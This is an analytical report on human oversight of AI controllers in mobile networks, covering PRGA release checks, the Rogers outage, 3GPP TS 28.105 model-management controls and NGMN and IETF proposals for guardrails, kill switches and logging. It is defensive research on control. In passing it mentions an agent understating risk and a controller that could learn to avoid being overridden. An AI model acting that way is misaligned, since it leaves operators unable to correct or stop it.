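Here *k* is the risk class of the action (0.5 for sleep), *a* is the age of the agent's information as a fraction of the age limit, *c* measures conflict with other pending actions, and *u* is the fraction of the affected resources in use. With information six seconds old, no conflict and 20% use, the score is 0.15 + 0.06 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.25. Because this is below the 0.30 threshold, the executor can approve the action at once if a separate, statistically fitted estimate of the danger is also low enough.

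If the information is 24 seconds old, the score rises to 0.43. The executor then fetches more evidence, such as the spare capacity of neighbouring cells, and submits it to several verifiers. The action can proceed if all of them approve and the estimated danger is still acceptable, but a single veto stops it. If nobody vetoes but someone is unsure, the proposal goes to a person for approval. The executor must also fetch evidence when its own score differs from the agent's by more than 0.15, so an agent that understates the risk is checked more closely.

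If evidence arrives too late or exceeds the data allowance, PRGA's executor rejects any action for which evidence was compulsory. It may still allow a reversible action without evidence if the action's score is no higher than 0.50 and its estimated danger is within a stricter limit. The sleep command with a score of 0.43 could qualify.

Just before sending a command, the executor checks that the affected configuration still has the version number on which it based the approval. If another agent has changed the configuration since then, the executor refuses to send the command and tells the planning agent why. The planning agent may try again only if something relevant has changed, such as a corrected value or a new configuration. With the default of three retries, the executor evaluates a request at most four times. After two attempts in a row without a relevant change, the request goes to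 the human gate.

### What the PRGA tests measured

Liu and colleagues' headline result is a rise in on-time deliveries from 77.3% to 89.9% in a software emulation of a base station with one phone. A scripted controller, not a language model, chose how much radio capacity to open for each data transfer. Another program kept changing the same setting, so some of the controller's commands were out of date when they arrived, and the release check blocked them.

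After a refusal, one version of the controller waited for its next regular decision, up to a second away. The other immediately read the current setting, recalculated and sent a new command. Each version handled 405 transfers, of which 313 arrived on time with waiting and 364 with the immediate retry. The immediate retry needed about 6% more commands. Both versions had the same release check and neither applied an outdated command, so the gain comes from a better response to refusals. The test did not compare a network with PRGA to one without it. It also didn't cover the use of refusal reasons, because the scripted controller ignored them.

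In a separate offline test, scripted planners tried to get rejected requests approved, including some that were impossible from the start. With PRGA's limits, every request reached a final decision, and half of the impossible ones went to a person. A planner that read the reasons for rejection but had no retry limit kept revising that half until it reached the researchers' cap of 24 submissions. For requests that the planner could repair, PRGA's waiting times between attempts raised the median time from 0.50 to 0.70 seconds.

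An additional guard in the emulation stopped agents from sending commands while another agent had exclusive use of the same resource. Such commands occurred in 66 of 72 test windows without the guard and in none with it. But the guard could not identify which agent held the exclusive right, and also refused 368 requests from agents that held it. The share of ordinary requests that succeeded fell by about eight percentage points.

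PRGA is meant to fetch evidence only when needed, but in the offline simulations the basic version fetched it for 81% of requests. It used about 7% less data than always fetching. A decision took 3 milliseconds without evidence and 1.8 seconds with it. The slower time is acceptable for cell sleep but too slow for an xApp.

A simpler design also scored better on energy saving. Liu and colleagues built a version of a conventional shield that refuses an action when the affected cells are too busy. It scored 3.86 on their energy measure against PRGA's 3.15, with nearly the same rate of unsafe actions, just under 1%, and never called on a person. The measure credits a fixed amount for each type of action rather than counting the energy saved. These runs also left out the check for outdated approvals, which is PRGA's main advantage. Still, the results give an operator little reason to add the evidence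 stage for cell sleep alone. The simulated verifiers voted at random, with vetoes more likely at higher risk and load, so it is still unknown how well real ones would recognize a dangerous action.

In the same energy-saving runs, PRGA handed 5% of decisions to people. If that share applied to the network of 10,000 cells, engineers would receive 48,000 requests a day, and handling them at a minute each would take 100 engineers. The simulation deliberately included conflicting requests, so the real share might be lower. But at that pace, a team of five could handle only 2,400 requests a day, or 0.25% of all decisions. Liu and colleagues counted a handoff as the end of the attempt and did not model the engineer's response time, workload or accuracy.

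### The Rogers outage

Evidence about people under these conditions has to come from real failures. On 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and fixed networks across the country, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Employees had deleted a filter from the configuration of some routers, which then flooded the core routers with more data than they could process. No learning controller was involved. The core failed within 15 minutes of the first deletion, and service did not fully return until the next morning.

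The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the Canadian telecoms regulator, the CRTC, published. But Rogers' algorithm took past success into account, so it lowered the rating to medium and then to low after the earlier phases went well. The low rating meant staff did not have to examine the change more closely, seek approval from senior colleagues or test it in a laboratory.

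The process included human review, but the change skipped it because the algorithm rated it low-risk. Xona Partners say this rating went against industry practice, because this type of routing change is dangerous regardless of how earlier phases went. The success of the first five steps was evidence that the sixth was safe only if the sixth could fail in the same way.

Guard Rail Validation might not have done better. If an autonomous agent had proposed to delete the filter on the first router, Sharma's scores would have rated this as an immediately reversible configuration change to one element. If the software classified the service as ordinary broadband, the total would be 7, the same as for changing the power of a single cell. If its data showed that the router also carried emergency calls, the total would be 10, which requires one validator. The scores do not account for how many other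 elements depend on the changed one, unless engineers include this in the score for reach.

A fixed limit would have worked without any risk rating. Xona Partners find that Rogers could have prevented the failure by limiting how much routing data each core router would accept. Rogers added this limit only after the outage, along with a new risk algorithm that would have rated the deletion as high risk.

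### What an engineer needs in order to intervene

Once the core had failed, Rogers's engineers had full authority to reverse the change but could not, because they reached the network's equipment through a management network that ran over the failed core. Technicians had to travel to the routers. Many of the engineers also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet. Staff took more than two hours to reach the operations centre, and about five hours passed before Rogers sent SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites.

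An override for a controller has the same weakness if the command travels over the network that the controller manages. Rogers has since built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (July 2024) stated that the measures had addressed the cause of the outage and that Rogers had confirmed carrying out all of them. An operator could also let a controller's permissions expire unless engineers or a monitoring system renew them. Base stations that lost contact would then return to safe settings by themselves, provided those settings were still safe.

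Engineers who have access to a failed network still need information to repair it. Rogers's engineers did not at first have the error logs from the failed routers and needed about 14 hours to find the cause. The company had made several changes that night, and the team suspected two of them. Technicians concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the fault was in the routers that had flooded them. The search would be harder with a learning controller that makes 40,000 decisions an hour across 10,000 cells. Nokia wants each decision recorded with the data behind it and the version of the model that made it. PRGA writes at least a short record of every final decision before it replies to the agent. Engineers also need to store these records where they can still read them during an outage.

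Engineers then need a way to undo the change. Routers can be set to restore their previous configuration automatically if the engineer loses contact before confirming a change. Rogers had not switched this function on, although Xona Partners are unsure whether it would have helped. PRGA checks that a reversible action comes with an undo procedure, but Liu and colleagues point out that this does not establish that the network can physically recover. With a learning controller, restoring the settings may not be enough, because the policy that made the change is still in place and may make it again 15 minutes later. Engineers should therefore also be able to freeze learning or reinstate an earlier version of the policy.

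Rogers's staff had at most 15 minutes between the first deletion and the failure of the core, so a careful review beforehand would have helped far more than a quick reaction. But the network changes while an action waits for human approval. If an engineer takes two minutes to approve a cell's shutdown, the data behind the decision is at least two minutes old, four times PRGA's 30-second limit. The system should therefore repeat its checks with new data after the approval.

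The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the system proposes putting a cell to sleep, the cell can stay awake, which wastes a little energy. But waiting causes harm when the proposal is to wake a cell during a sudden crowd. Such actions should go ahead within fixed limits, and an engineer can review them later.

### Attention and routine approval

An engineer with time, data and access may still approve a bad proposal out of habit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them properly. Requiring human approval encourages this, because most of the proposals that reach the engineer will be harmless.

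Suppose one in 1,000 of the AI's proposals is harmful and an engineer receives 480 proposals a day, so a harmful one arrives about every two days. An engineer who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.9% of the time, and their approval log looks almost the same as a careful colleague's. The operator could tell them apart by occasionally inserting proposals it knows are harmful, set up so that approving them doesn't change the network, and counting how many each engineer catches.

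The evidence from networks is thin. Sharma tested nothing with people, and PRGA's simulations include a human gate but do not model the human. In the related Rogers case, the algorithm treated a run of successes as grounds for less scrutiny. A tired engineer might make the same inference, but at Rogers it was a written procedure. Xona Partners do not report that anyone saw a warning and went ahead anyway.

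Still, the case is relevant to how operators give a controller more freedom. Nokia recommends that a new system only give advice at first, then act within limits once monitoring and rollback have been shown to work on the live network, and gain wider scope as trust grows. This is sensible as long as the trust comes from successes with the same kind of action. A year of putting suburban cells to sleep without trouble is little evidence that a controller can safely switch off the only cell in a valley. Sharma's score does not fall with an agent's past success, which avoids Rogers's mistake. However, when two agents' actions conflict, the agents' reliability records help decide which one prevails, and those records rank above the operator's own rules.

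### Who has the authority

Equipment makers say operators should stay in charge. Akhil Gokul of Ericsson told Fierce Network that operators can keep control of their networks even if another company hosts the model, as long as they set its goals and permissions and can see what it does. Arjun Nanjundappa of Samsung thinks operators should own the guardrails, the agent's memory and its connections to network tools, but not necessarily the underlying model. He suggests, for example, limiting an agent to one slice so that a bad repair cannot spread.

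These are statements of principle from companies that sell the systems, and an operator can check them against a contract. It might ask whether its engineers can change a threshold, read the decision log and switch off the controller without the supplier's help. With a closed product, they may not be able to, even if the operator formally sets the policy.

The suppliers Nokia and Ericsson both said that liability for an outage caused by an AI system's change depends on the design, the contract, the authority given to the agent, the law and the facts of the incident. An operator that accepts responsibility for the outcome therefore has good reason to settle these points before the controller makes its first change.

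## What 3GPP requires and what it leaves open

An operator can require in each contract that its engineers be able to read a controller's decisions and switch the controller off, but three suppliers may provide three different switches. 3GPP can define a common switch because operators and suppliers around the world already build to its specifications. Release 19 lets operators train, test, load and switch off whole models. It contains much less about individual decisions and does not yet support controllers that learn continuously on the live network.

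### How a proposal becomes a requirement

3GPP is a partnership of seven regional standards bodies. Its members, mainly equipment makers, chip makers and operators, send written proposals to working groups, which decide by consensus where possible. SA1 works on service requirements, which describe what a network should be able to do for its users. SA5 works on management, the software operators use to run the network, and several RAN groups work on radio.

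3GPP usually starts work on a large topic with a study. *TR 28.908* (2024), its Release 18 study of AI management, presents use cases, potential requirements, possible solutions and an evaluation for each topic, in that order. 3GPP's drafting rules allow the word "shall" in specifications but not in study reports, so a potential requirement in a study is not binding.

Members then propose changes to a specification through change requests. In 3GPP's *Input to DraftCR Rel-19 TS 28.105 Add Procedure for ML Model LCM* (2025), for example, ZTE and NEC asked SA5's August 2025 meeting in Gothenburg to add a procedure for managing a model's life cycle. Sponsors also state on the form what would happen without the change. In 3GPP's *Rel 19 Input to draftCR TS28.105 Update AIML emulation environment*, they state that the data model for an agreed use case would be incomplete. A request remains its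 sponsors' proposal until 3GPP approves it.

3GPP publishes the approved changes in releases. In version 19.3.0 of a specification, 19 is the release, 3 counts substantive changes and 0 counts editorial corrections. Within a specification, "shall" marks a mandatory requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. For example, 3GPP's study *TR 28.858* (2024) covered explanations of AI decisions, and a year later the specification included them as a recommendation ("should"), not a requirement.

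A "shall" requirement in a 3GPP specification is not legally binding by itself. Vendors have reason to comply when an operator's contract requires it, when equipment that ignores it may not work with other equipment, or when a regulator refers to it. Contracts probably matter most for AI management, since a base station can carry calls without giving the operator a standard way to switch off its AI. An operator can also use a contract to make an optional feature compulsory.

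### Controls over a whole model

SA5's specification for managing AI is TS 28.105, which ETSI, the European standards body, publishes as *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). In 3GPP's *AI/ML management*, SA5 says it does this work because a deployed model can improve or degrade the network, so AI has to be "operable, manageable, and accountable" in every phase.

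TS 28.105 divides a model's life into training, testing, emulation (trying the model out in a copy of the network), deployment and inference (running the trained model on new data). In each phase, a piece of software called the producer offers a service to a consumer. The consumer may be an operator or another network or management function. A program can therefore exercise any power that a requirement gives to an "authorized consumer", and none of the numbered requirements calls for a decision by a person.

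The table shows the main controls in version 19.3.0, from October 2025.

| Control | Status | Who can start it | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and retraining | Shall | The consumer, or the producer once performance crosses a threshold | A model |
| Testing | Shall | The consumer, or the producer under the consumer's policy | A model or a group of models |
| Emulation | Should; operators can skip the phase | The consumer | A model or an inference function |
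| Loading into the network | Shall | The consumer, or the producer under the consumer's policy | One or more models |
| Activation and deactivation | Should | The consumer, or the producer under the consumer's policy | An inference function |
| Performance reports | Shall | The consumer | A model or an inference function, and its outputs |
| Confidence score | Shall | The consumer | A single decision |
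| Explanation | Should | The producer reports it | A single output |

Most of the mandatory requirements oblige the supplier to offer a control but do not oblige the operator to use it. For example, the testing software must let a consumer request a test, but no numbered requirement forbids an operator from loading an untested model.

The requirements and the data model that implements them don't always match. The ability to deactivate an inference function is only a recommendation in the requirements, but the data model makes the attribute that switches it on and off mandatory. For loading, the requirements say that the producer shall let the consumer control the process, but the attributes for suspending and cancelling it are optional in the data model. The confidence score is also mandatory in the requirements and optional in the data model. An operator's contracts should therefore name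 the attributes it needs instead of asking only for conformity with TS 28.105.

The specification leaves a larger gap for emulation. A consumer should be able to request an emulation and choose its environment. But the class that represents the emulation function has no attributes of its own, and according to ETSI's edition, the way to trigger an emulation is out of scope. Two suppliers could therefore both offer emulation but need different commands to start it.

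The performance indicators that TS 28.105 lists for testing, such as accuracy and mean squared error, measure how well a model's outputs match known answers, not whether acting on those outputs is safe. A model that correctly forecasts zero traffic for the only emergency cell in a valley would get a perfect score, even if shutting down the cell because of that forecast was dangerous. The list isn't exhaustive, so an operator could ask for a measure of harm, but it would have to define the measure itself.

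### Retraining and replacement without a person

The controls can also run as a closed loop. Suppose an operator's load forecaster has an average error of 3 percentage points and the operator sets the retraining threshold at 4. After a new shopping centre opens, the error rises to 5. The producer retrains the model, tests the new version on data it has not seen and loads it into the base stations. TS 28.105 allows this without a specific request from the consumer, to make AI operations more autonomous. The operator sets a loading policy in advance, for example a test error below 3 points and a time between 2:00 and 4:00. The producer may load the new version only if every condition is met, but no engineer needs to see it first.

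A separate, optional setting specifies the minimum performance gain that a new version must achieve when a consumer requests an update. If the minimum is 5%, the producer has to reject a version that is 4% better. If the minimum is zero, the producer should apply the new version even without a noticeable gain. The setting covers only performance, so a version that saves 6% more energy by leaving a few homes without service could pass.

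If a model performs badly on the live network, engineers can deactivate it and run the network without AI optimization, or restore an earlier version that worked better. They can also limit activation to specific equipment, a geographic area or a time window. For instance, an operator could keep a cell-sleep model running in the suburbs but switch it off around a stadium on match days.

A use case in TS 28.105 describes this return to an earlier version or to operation without AI, but the numbered requirements for that use case recommend only that the system be able to identify which model may be causing the trouble and collect performance data. Whether a good non-AI policy is ready to take over depends on the operator and its suppliers.

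### Closed loops and intents

SA5 specifies closed loops in TS 28.535 and intents in TS 28.312. A closed loop measures a service, compares it with a goal and adjusts the network. The operator can change the goal or disable the loop. With an intent, the operator sets a target, such as a data rate for an area, and the system works out the settings and reports whether it has met the target.

Both let the operator control the goal, but not each change made to reach it. Suppose the operator asks for 10% lower energy use in a district. A system could meet that intent by putting the only emergency cell to sleep, unless the operator has also set a target for emergency coverage. Changing the intent afterwards corrects later decisions but doesn't prevent the first shutdown.

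A simple intent may need only one model, while a complex one may need several and software to coordinate them. TS 28.105 therefore requires producers to tell an authorized consumer what each model can do. A model that makes decisions must come with a description of the objects it controls, the settings it changes and the measures it tries to improve. The producer must also match a consumer's targets to suitable models on request.

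An operator could use these descriptions to find conflicts between models that control the same setting, but not the indirect conflict between cell sleep and load balancing. The inference report could reveal that conflict if the supplier includes an optional part, which names the equipment and performance measures that an output may harm. If the cell-sleep model's report listed a possible increase in load on neighbouring cells, software could link it to the load-balancing model.

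### Falling back on the radio link

A phone can also run its own model, for example to predict which of a base station's antenna beams will reach it best. This is AI on the air interface, the radio link between phone and base station. A poor prediction can disrupt the connection long before an engineer could react, so the system needs an automatic way to monitor the model and return to a conventional method.

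3GPP (2025) reported on a talk by Juan Montojo of Qualcomm, who led the work on AI for the air interface. He said 3GPP's priorities included performance monitoring, activation and deactivation, operator control, testing and consistent behaviour across devices. 3GPP had no plans to specify the models themselves.

Who triggers the fallback affects how much control the operator has. 3GPP's Release 18 study of the air interface, TR 38.843, considered several options but did not require any of them. The network could decide to switch models or fall back, either on its own initiative or at the phone's request. The phone could also decide, either when an event defined by the network occurs or by itself, and in the last case it might not tell the network. If thousands of phones abandoned a faulty model without reporting it, users would be protected, but the operator might not find out that the model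 had failed. These options also apply to a whole model or function, so falling back changes how the phone handles later predictions but does not check each one before use.

For the base station, TS 28.105 covers models that save energy, balance load and manage handovers between cells. It recommends but does not require that a consumer monitor the network and either decide when to activate or deactivate these models or set a policy under which the producer does so.

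### Does any standard step check a single decision?

Sharma argues that no standard requires a check on an individual output before the network acts on it. He has an interest in finding this gap, because he proposes such a check, called Guard Rail Validation, and hopes SA5 will standardize it.

Most of TS 28.105 helps with finding faults. It requires the system to give an authorized consumer the model's outputs, an evaluation of them and information about the actions that followed. The system must also accept feedback on how well an output met the consumer's expectations. None of these requirements stops a harmful command. If a model orders the emergency cell to shut down, the consumer may learn of the order only after the network has carried it out.

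One passage in ETSI's edition counts against him. It lists the ability to configure "the allowed ranges of the inference output parameters" among the ways to manage inference. If an operator sets a range of 10 to 20 watts for transmit power, software could detect an output of 25 watts before changing the base station. Guard Rail Validation makes a similar comparison with operator limits for medium-risk decisions. But the capability appears only in an overview, not in the numbered requirements for inference, and the overview does not specify whether the system should clamp, replace or reject an output outside the range. A range also would not help with the emergency cell, because "off" is a normal setting for a cell.

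TS 28.105 describes a consumer that receives a model's output and decides not to act on it, perhaps because it lacks confidence in the output or wants to avoid a conflict with another action. Sharma's claim that systems assume a deployed model's outputs are safe to use directly is therefore too strong. The confidence score could inform the consumer's decision. A consumer might, for example, ignore any shutdown with a score below 90%. But TS 28.105 sets no criteria for refusing an output, so a consumer that acts on every one also conforms.

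The operator can limit a function's activation to certain equipment, areas or times, so his description of deactivation as all or nothing is incomplete too. But he is right that deactivation cannot block one decision and allow the next. If an engineer deactivates cell sleep across a valley to protect one cell, the other cells in the valley stop saving energy too.

Sharma bases his account on version 19.5.0 of TS 28.105, from 2026, and found no check there either. ruiyue's *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19* updated the machine-readable data model on 3GPP's server from 19.4.0 to 19.5.0 by adding five lines and removing ten. A new step for checking decisions would probably have needed more than that. But Sharma's claim covers all telecom standards, and TS 28.105 deals only with the management of AI. A specification for configuration changes in general could contain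 a check that applies whether a person or a model proposes the change. The evidence from TS 28.105 therefore supports only the narrower claim that 3GPP's main specification for managing AI allows a check on each decision but doesn't require one.

### Learning that continues after deployment

Controls over a whole model work best when the model stays the same between releases. Engineers can test version 12, load it and return to version 11 if it fails. A controller that updates its policy after every 15-minute decision would produce 96 versions a day, so testing one would reveal little about how the controller would behave the next day.

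TS 28.105 acknowledges this problem for reinforcement learning. It splits the controller into a training component, which updates the policy, and an inference component, which uses the policy to choose actions. In online mode, the two work together in real time on the network. The specification notes that testing and emulation might not take place as separate steps in this mode, and that new versions may reach the inference component automatically. It also states that the current release does not support online mode.

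In offline mode, software collects a set of states, actions and rewards over a period of time, and the training component then learns from this set. The new policy can go through testing and emulation before it reaches the network. The definition covers learning from old logs without any experiments, as Vannella and colleagues did with antenna tilt, but it also covers learning from data on the controller's own actions in a live network. For example, a controller could try different sleep thresholds on real cells for a week, stop for retraining and return with a new policy. This would still count as offline mode, even though the experiment had involved customers.

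The specification therefore also deals with exploration. It warns that trial and error may lead to unsafe operation, and that a controller needs to stay within a controlled range of settings. A consumer should be able to specify:

- whether training uses a simulation or the live network
- the area, equipment or hours that training covers
- which equipment the controller's actions may affect
- the range of settings it may explore
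- how far network performance may fall during training.

Suppose an operator lets a controller explore transmit powers between 10 and 20 watts in one district, from 1:00 to 5:00, as long as throughput falls by no more than 2%. The power limit is a guardrail in the strict sense because software can enforce it before each action. The throughput limit takes effect only after an action has reduced throughput, and a district-wide average can miss an outage in a few homes.

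All these requirements use "should". The data type for them has optional attributes for the environment, the affected equipment and the performance limit, but none for the range of settings. An operator that relies on such a range would have to agree with its supplier on how to express it.

The provisions for fallback are weaker still. According to the text, a set of actions is needed for when the controller behaves unexpectedly, such as switching to a method without reinforcement learning, returning to the previous time step or ending the learning process, but no numbered requirement covers them. If performance leaves the permitted range, the producer, which may well be the supplier's software, can choose the fallback. The actions also differ in effect, since returning to the previous time step leaves the faulty policy in control, while switching to a method without reinforcement learning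 does not.

When engineers end online training on a network, the inference component keeps running with its latest policy. This is useful if they want to freeze a controller that works well, but dangerous if the latest policy is the problem. Engineers need separate switches for suspending training and deactivating inference, and they need to know which one to use.

3GPP largely leaves what the controller learns to suppliers. "Rewards, states, and actions are not subject to standardization," according to a note in the specification. A consumer can name the performance measures that matter to it, but the supplier decides how to turn them into a reward. The operator may therefore not know how the controller weighs slower service for users against energy savings. The specification also leaves open whether the software should record the controller's original action or the one a shield put in its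 place, although that choice affects what the controller learns.

According to Montojo, work on the air interface had so far similarly assumed that models finish training before they reach a commercial network. This restriction protects users from experiments, but it also means that a phone's model cannot adapt by itself when conditions change.

### Plans for 6G

Montojo expected this to change. According to 3GPP's report of his talk, some forms of online training could grow from the start of 6G, and AI will be part of Release 21, the first with 6G specifications, from day one. These were a leading participant's expectations in February 2025. 3GPP has not yet finished Release 21, so no completed 6G specification requires suppliers to build in human approval before an agent acts.

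Writers on 6G often confuse proposals, studies and requirements. Sharma, for instance, writes that SA5 is studying autonomous management for 6G, but the document he cites is a proposal to a different group, SA2, which works on architecture. Huawei and its subsidiary HiSilicon wrote it for SA2's August 2025 meeting, and it covers AI in the 6G architecture. SA1's study of 6G use cases, TR 22.870, includes AI agents, but a use case only describes something a future network might support. It may lead to a potential requirement, which 3GPP can still change or drop before it writes a specification.

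SA5's next work on AI management is partly for 5G. In July 2025, *AI/ML Management* (Al-Kanani and Yao, 2025) listed the group's planned Release 20 work under 5G-Advanced, the later releases of 5G. In October 2025, the draft of a new SA5 study, 3GPP's *TR 28.882* (2025), still had placeholders for the model-training use cases, potential requirements and solutions.

3GPP has agreed on five principles for operator control, which operators pushed for, but they concern data. They call for secure data, respect for privacy and user consent, operator control over the transfer of data from phones, full visibility of standardized data for the operator, and a design that can be extended later. The third lets an operator start, manage and stop the transfer of data that phones collect for AI. 3GPP compares some of the principles to those of the European Union's AI Act. None of the five gives an engineer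 the power to stop or reverse an AI agent's decision, so an operator could have full control over the agent's training data and still be unable to override its next command.

### What should 3GPP standardize?

So far, 3GPP has mostly standardized the interfaces and records through which operators supervise AI algorithms, rather than the algorithms themselves or limits on what they may do. TS 28.105 treats the algorithm behind a model as proprietary and out of scope, and it doesn't assume that one supplier's model will run in another supplier's equipment. Where models need to learn from one another, it provides for exchanging knowledge, such as a table of recommended outputs, instead of the model.

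Common interfaces are most useful when something goes wrong. An operator with five management tools and base stations from four suppliers may need up to 20 connections between tools and equipment if each supplier has its own commands for stopping a controller. With one standard interface, it needs nine, one for each tool and each supplier. More importantly, an engineer can send the same command to every base station during an outage, without having to remember which suppliers call it "suspend" and which call it "lock".

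Controllers from different suppliers also need a common signal for interruptions, so that overriding one does not distort what its neighbours learn. No supplier can provide this signal alone, however good its algorithm is.

Sharma wants 3GPP to also standardize how systems check decisions, including the messages between a controller and its validators. His framework would let operators choose their own weights and thresholds, so a standard would not have to set specific limits. A common check could also make it easier to compare suppliers. At present, one supplier may call a shutdown "validated" because three independent models approved it, while another may use the same word because a value was within range.

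A standard that specifies a check in detail would spread any mistake in it to every network that follows the standard. For example, Guard Rail Validation's rule against quick reversals could hinder exploration. If 3GPP had adopted that rule in Release 19, suppliers might have built it into their products before anyone knew how much it slowed learning. Operators could change the check's weight, but could not easily change its structure.

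The same concern applies to rules for learning. If 3GPP required every controller to learn from the action that the network carried out, the rule would favour off-policy methods over on-policy ones, and suppliers would have to wait for a later release to correct it.

A worldwide limit on behaviour would have to suit very different places. A 5% ceiling on slowed users may be reasonable in a city with overlapping cells but far too loose for the only cell in a valley. 3GPP could instead standardize how an operator expresses a limit and what a system has to do when a controller reaches it. TS 28.105 would then need to require support for allowed output ranges and define what happens to an output outside them, neither of which it does now.

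Montojo thought 6G specifications could become less "watertight", so that AI could use data to choose the best settings for some functions. Suppliers would have more freedom to improve performance, but engineers would have less fixed behaviour to test against and so would depend more on evidence from the running system. For example, if a specification prescribes how a phone chooses a beam, a tester can check each choice against the rule, but if a model chooses, the tester has to judge the results over many situations and may not see a rare failure.

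A narrow standard could require records of interventions without prescribing how each supplier's algorithm learns from them. For each decision that a guardrail or an engineer changes, the record would include the proposed action, the executed action, the time, the reason and who or what intervened. Engineers could then read the same fields for every supplier. The records would not prevent harmful actions by themselves, and collecting them would take storage and processing. But they would show which action took effect and whether the controller should learn from the change, both of which were important in the experiments on shields and interruptions.

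Even a record like this needs a common vocabulary. 3GPP's groups have developed AI features for the core network, the radio link and the management system in parallel. *TR 22.850* (draft, December 2025) examines whether these groups use terms such as retraining, activation and deactivation consistently. If one group used "deactivated" to mean that a model had stopped learning and another used it to mean that the model had stopped acting, an engineer reading the record during an outage could wrongly conclude that the controller was off.

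## Requirements from other industry bodies and the law

Operators' alliances, other standards bodies and legislators have also written requirements for network controllers, which vary widely in how binding they are. The broadest list is in *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report on AI agents by NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators. NGMN does not set standards, and it warns readers not to design products based on the report. The report's requirements are recommendations that an operator can copy into a contract.

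*Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, 2026) describes what engineers need in order to watch and stop network-management agents. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols. The draft is not a standard, does not yet propose a protocol, and expires on 7 January 2027. TM Forum offers operators a voluntary certificate. Of these, only the European Union's AI Act has the force of law, and its strictest duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

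### Limits on actions

NGMN recommends three checks in sequence. An input guardrail examines each request for safety, validity and security. A policy engine then applies the operator's rules, and an output guardrail inspects the resulting command before it changes live equipment. NGMN includes the last check because an agent can turn a logical decision into a faulty command. It might rightly decide to put an idle suburban cell to sleep, for example, but issue a command that names the only emergency cell in a valley instead. The output guardrail works like a shield, but NGMN does not specify how to define the safe set or what should replace a blocked command.

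Wu argues that most current guardrails inspect the text that enters or leaves a language model, not the commands that reach the network. They also check each action separately. For example, if a guardrail lets an agent lower a cell's power by up to 1 watt per change, eight permitted changes can take the cell from 15 watts to 7, even though it needs 10 to reach homes at its edge. Wu therefore asks for controls that assess whole sequences of actions.

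Wu also claims that fixed rules cannot reliably constrain an agent, yet defines control as setting a deterministic boundary before the agent acts. These positions are compatible if the rules apply to the agent's commands. Engineers cannot predict how an agent will reason, but a rule setting a 10-watt minimum blocks a 7-watt command regardless of the reasoning behind it.

Other bodies mainly provide a framework in which an operator can set such limits. For example, the O-RAN Alliance's three classes of conflict help engineers recognize when applications interfere with one another but do not specify which application should take priority. NGMN recommends that agents negotiate minor conflicts among themselves, and that a supervising agent or an agreed procedure resolve risky ones under the operator's policies.

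ETSI's group on zero-touch network and service management (ZSM) defines an architecture of nested closed loops but, according to NGMN, does not yet prescribe how agents should be built or interact. Another ETSI group, on experiential networked intelligence (ENI), works on how AI can take context and policy into account when it manages a network. ITU-T, the standardization arm of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, has a focus group on autonomous networks that gathers industry findings to advise on frameworks for the years before 6G. NGMN considers this work to be at an early stage. An operator could follow any of these architectures without having a rule that keeps the emergency cell awake.

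### Human override

NGMN asks for fallback modes, a kill switch, and consoles from which engineers can oversee agents. Either engineers or software can trigger the kill switch, with software doing so when performance, agent behaviour or security crosses a critical limit. The agent must then shut down in an orderly way that protects the live network and saves its logs.

Stopping an agent abruptly can also cause harm. Suppose an agent has moved half the users out of a cell and raised the power of the neighbouring cell to receive the rest. If engineers then end the agent's process, the users stay divided between the two cells and the neighbour keeps transmitting at high power. Wu criticizes current methods for this reason. Engineers can kill a process or revoke its access key, but neither preserves the agent's state or lets them stop one type of action while the others continue.

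Wu asks for ways to redirect an agent, narrow its scope, save a checkpoint, suspend a task, roll back changes and terminate the agent. An authorized person or system outside the agent's software should be able to order any of these and receive a guaranteed response. Some agent frameworks can already pause for human guidance, but engineers have no common interface for using that function. Wu cites a draft TM Forum guide on intervention and control.

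NGMN's orderly shutdown and Wu's call for immediate suspension can conflict. If an agent is flooding routers with bad configurations, every extra second of orderly shutdown adds to the damage. One solution is to block new commands immediately, using a mechanism outside the agent, and then let trusted software complete or reverse the unfinished ones. Neither NGMN nor Wu specifies what a learning controller should record when an engineer steps in. A supplier could therefore do everything they ask for on override and still deliver a controller that learns to avoid being overridden.

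### Agent identity and permissions

NGMN wants every agent to have a provable identity, a narrow role and only the access its task requires. The system should grant access just before the task and withdraw it afterwards. For example, a cell-sleep agent might receive permission to change the cells in one district for ten minutes, with no access to other districts or to the alarms that alert engineers.

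Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, who led the NGMN project, say in an interview for Fierce Network's *NGMN* that a proof of concept with a single agent can do without a formal identity, but that identities are essential once several agents work on a live network. Without identities, an operator could end up with unapproved agents whose actions nobody can trace. Reindl and Klas do not know how many operators already use them.

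The O-RAN Alliance also works on AI security, but NGMN still finds no standard framework for agent identity and authorization across network domains. Delegation is a particular problem because, as Wu points out, current frameworks do not settle how much of one agent's authority a second agent should inherit. If a regional agent with authority over 500 cells asks another agent to repair one of them, the safest choice is to give the second agent access to only that cell, and only until the repair ends.

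NGMN also recommends a reputation score, based on an agent's past behaviour, that affects how much autonomy it receives. For this to work, the agent's identity should stay the same throughout its life. But a controller that keeps learning changes its policy under the same identity, so a good record from January may belong to a policy that no longer exists in June. NGMN would give old results less weight over time, but a gradual discount does not detect a sudden change. The score could also repeat the mistake in Rogers's risk algorithm, which treated success with earlier steps as evidence that a different step was safe. An operator could avoid both problems by keeping a separate score for each policy version and type of action.

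### Logging

NGMN asks that agents produce logs and traces detailed enough for engineers to understand why an agent acted. TM Forum goes further. Guy Lupo, who leads its work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV that operators need to be able to reconstruct a decision, not just know that an event occurred. For each action, they should be able to trace the model's origin and training data, find the instructions behind the decision and check that the agent stayed within its permissions.

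TM Forum's Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, announced in October 2026 with ten founding operators, covers what Lupo calls the four Ps: policy, people, process and platform controls. Operators must show how they put each control into practice and how well it works. The certificate therefore concerns how an operator governs its AI and does not prove that a particular controller's next action will be safe.

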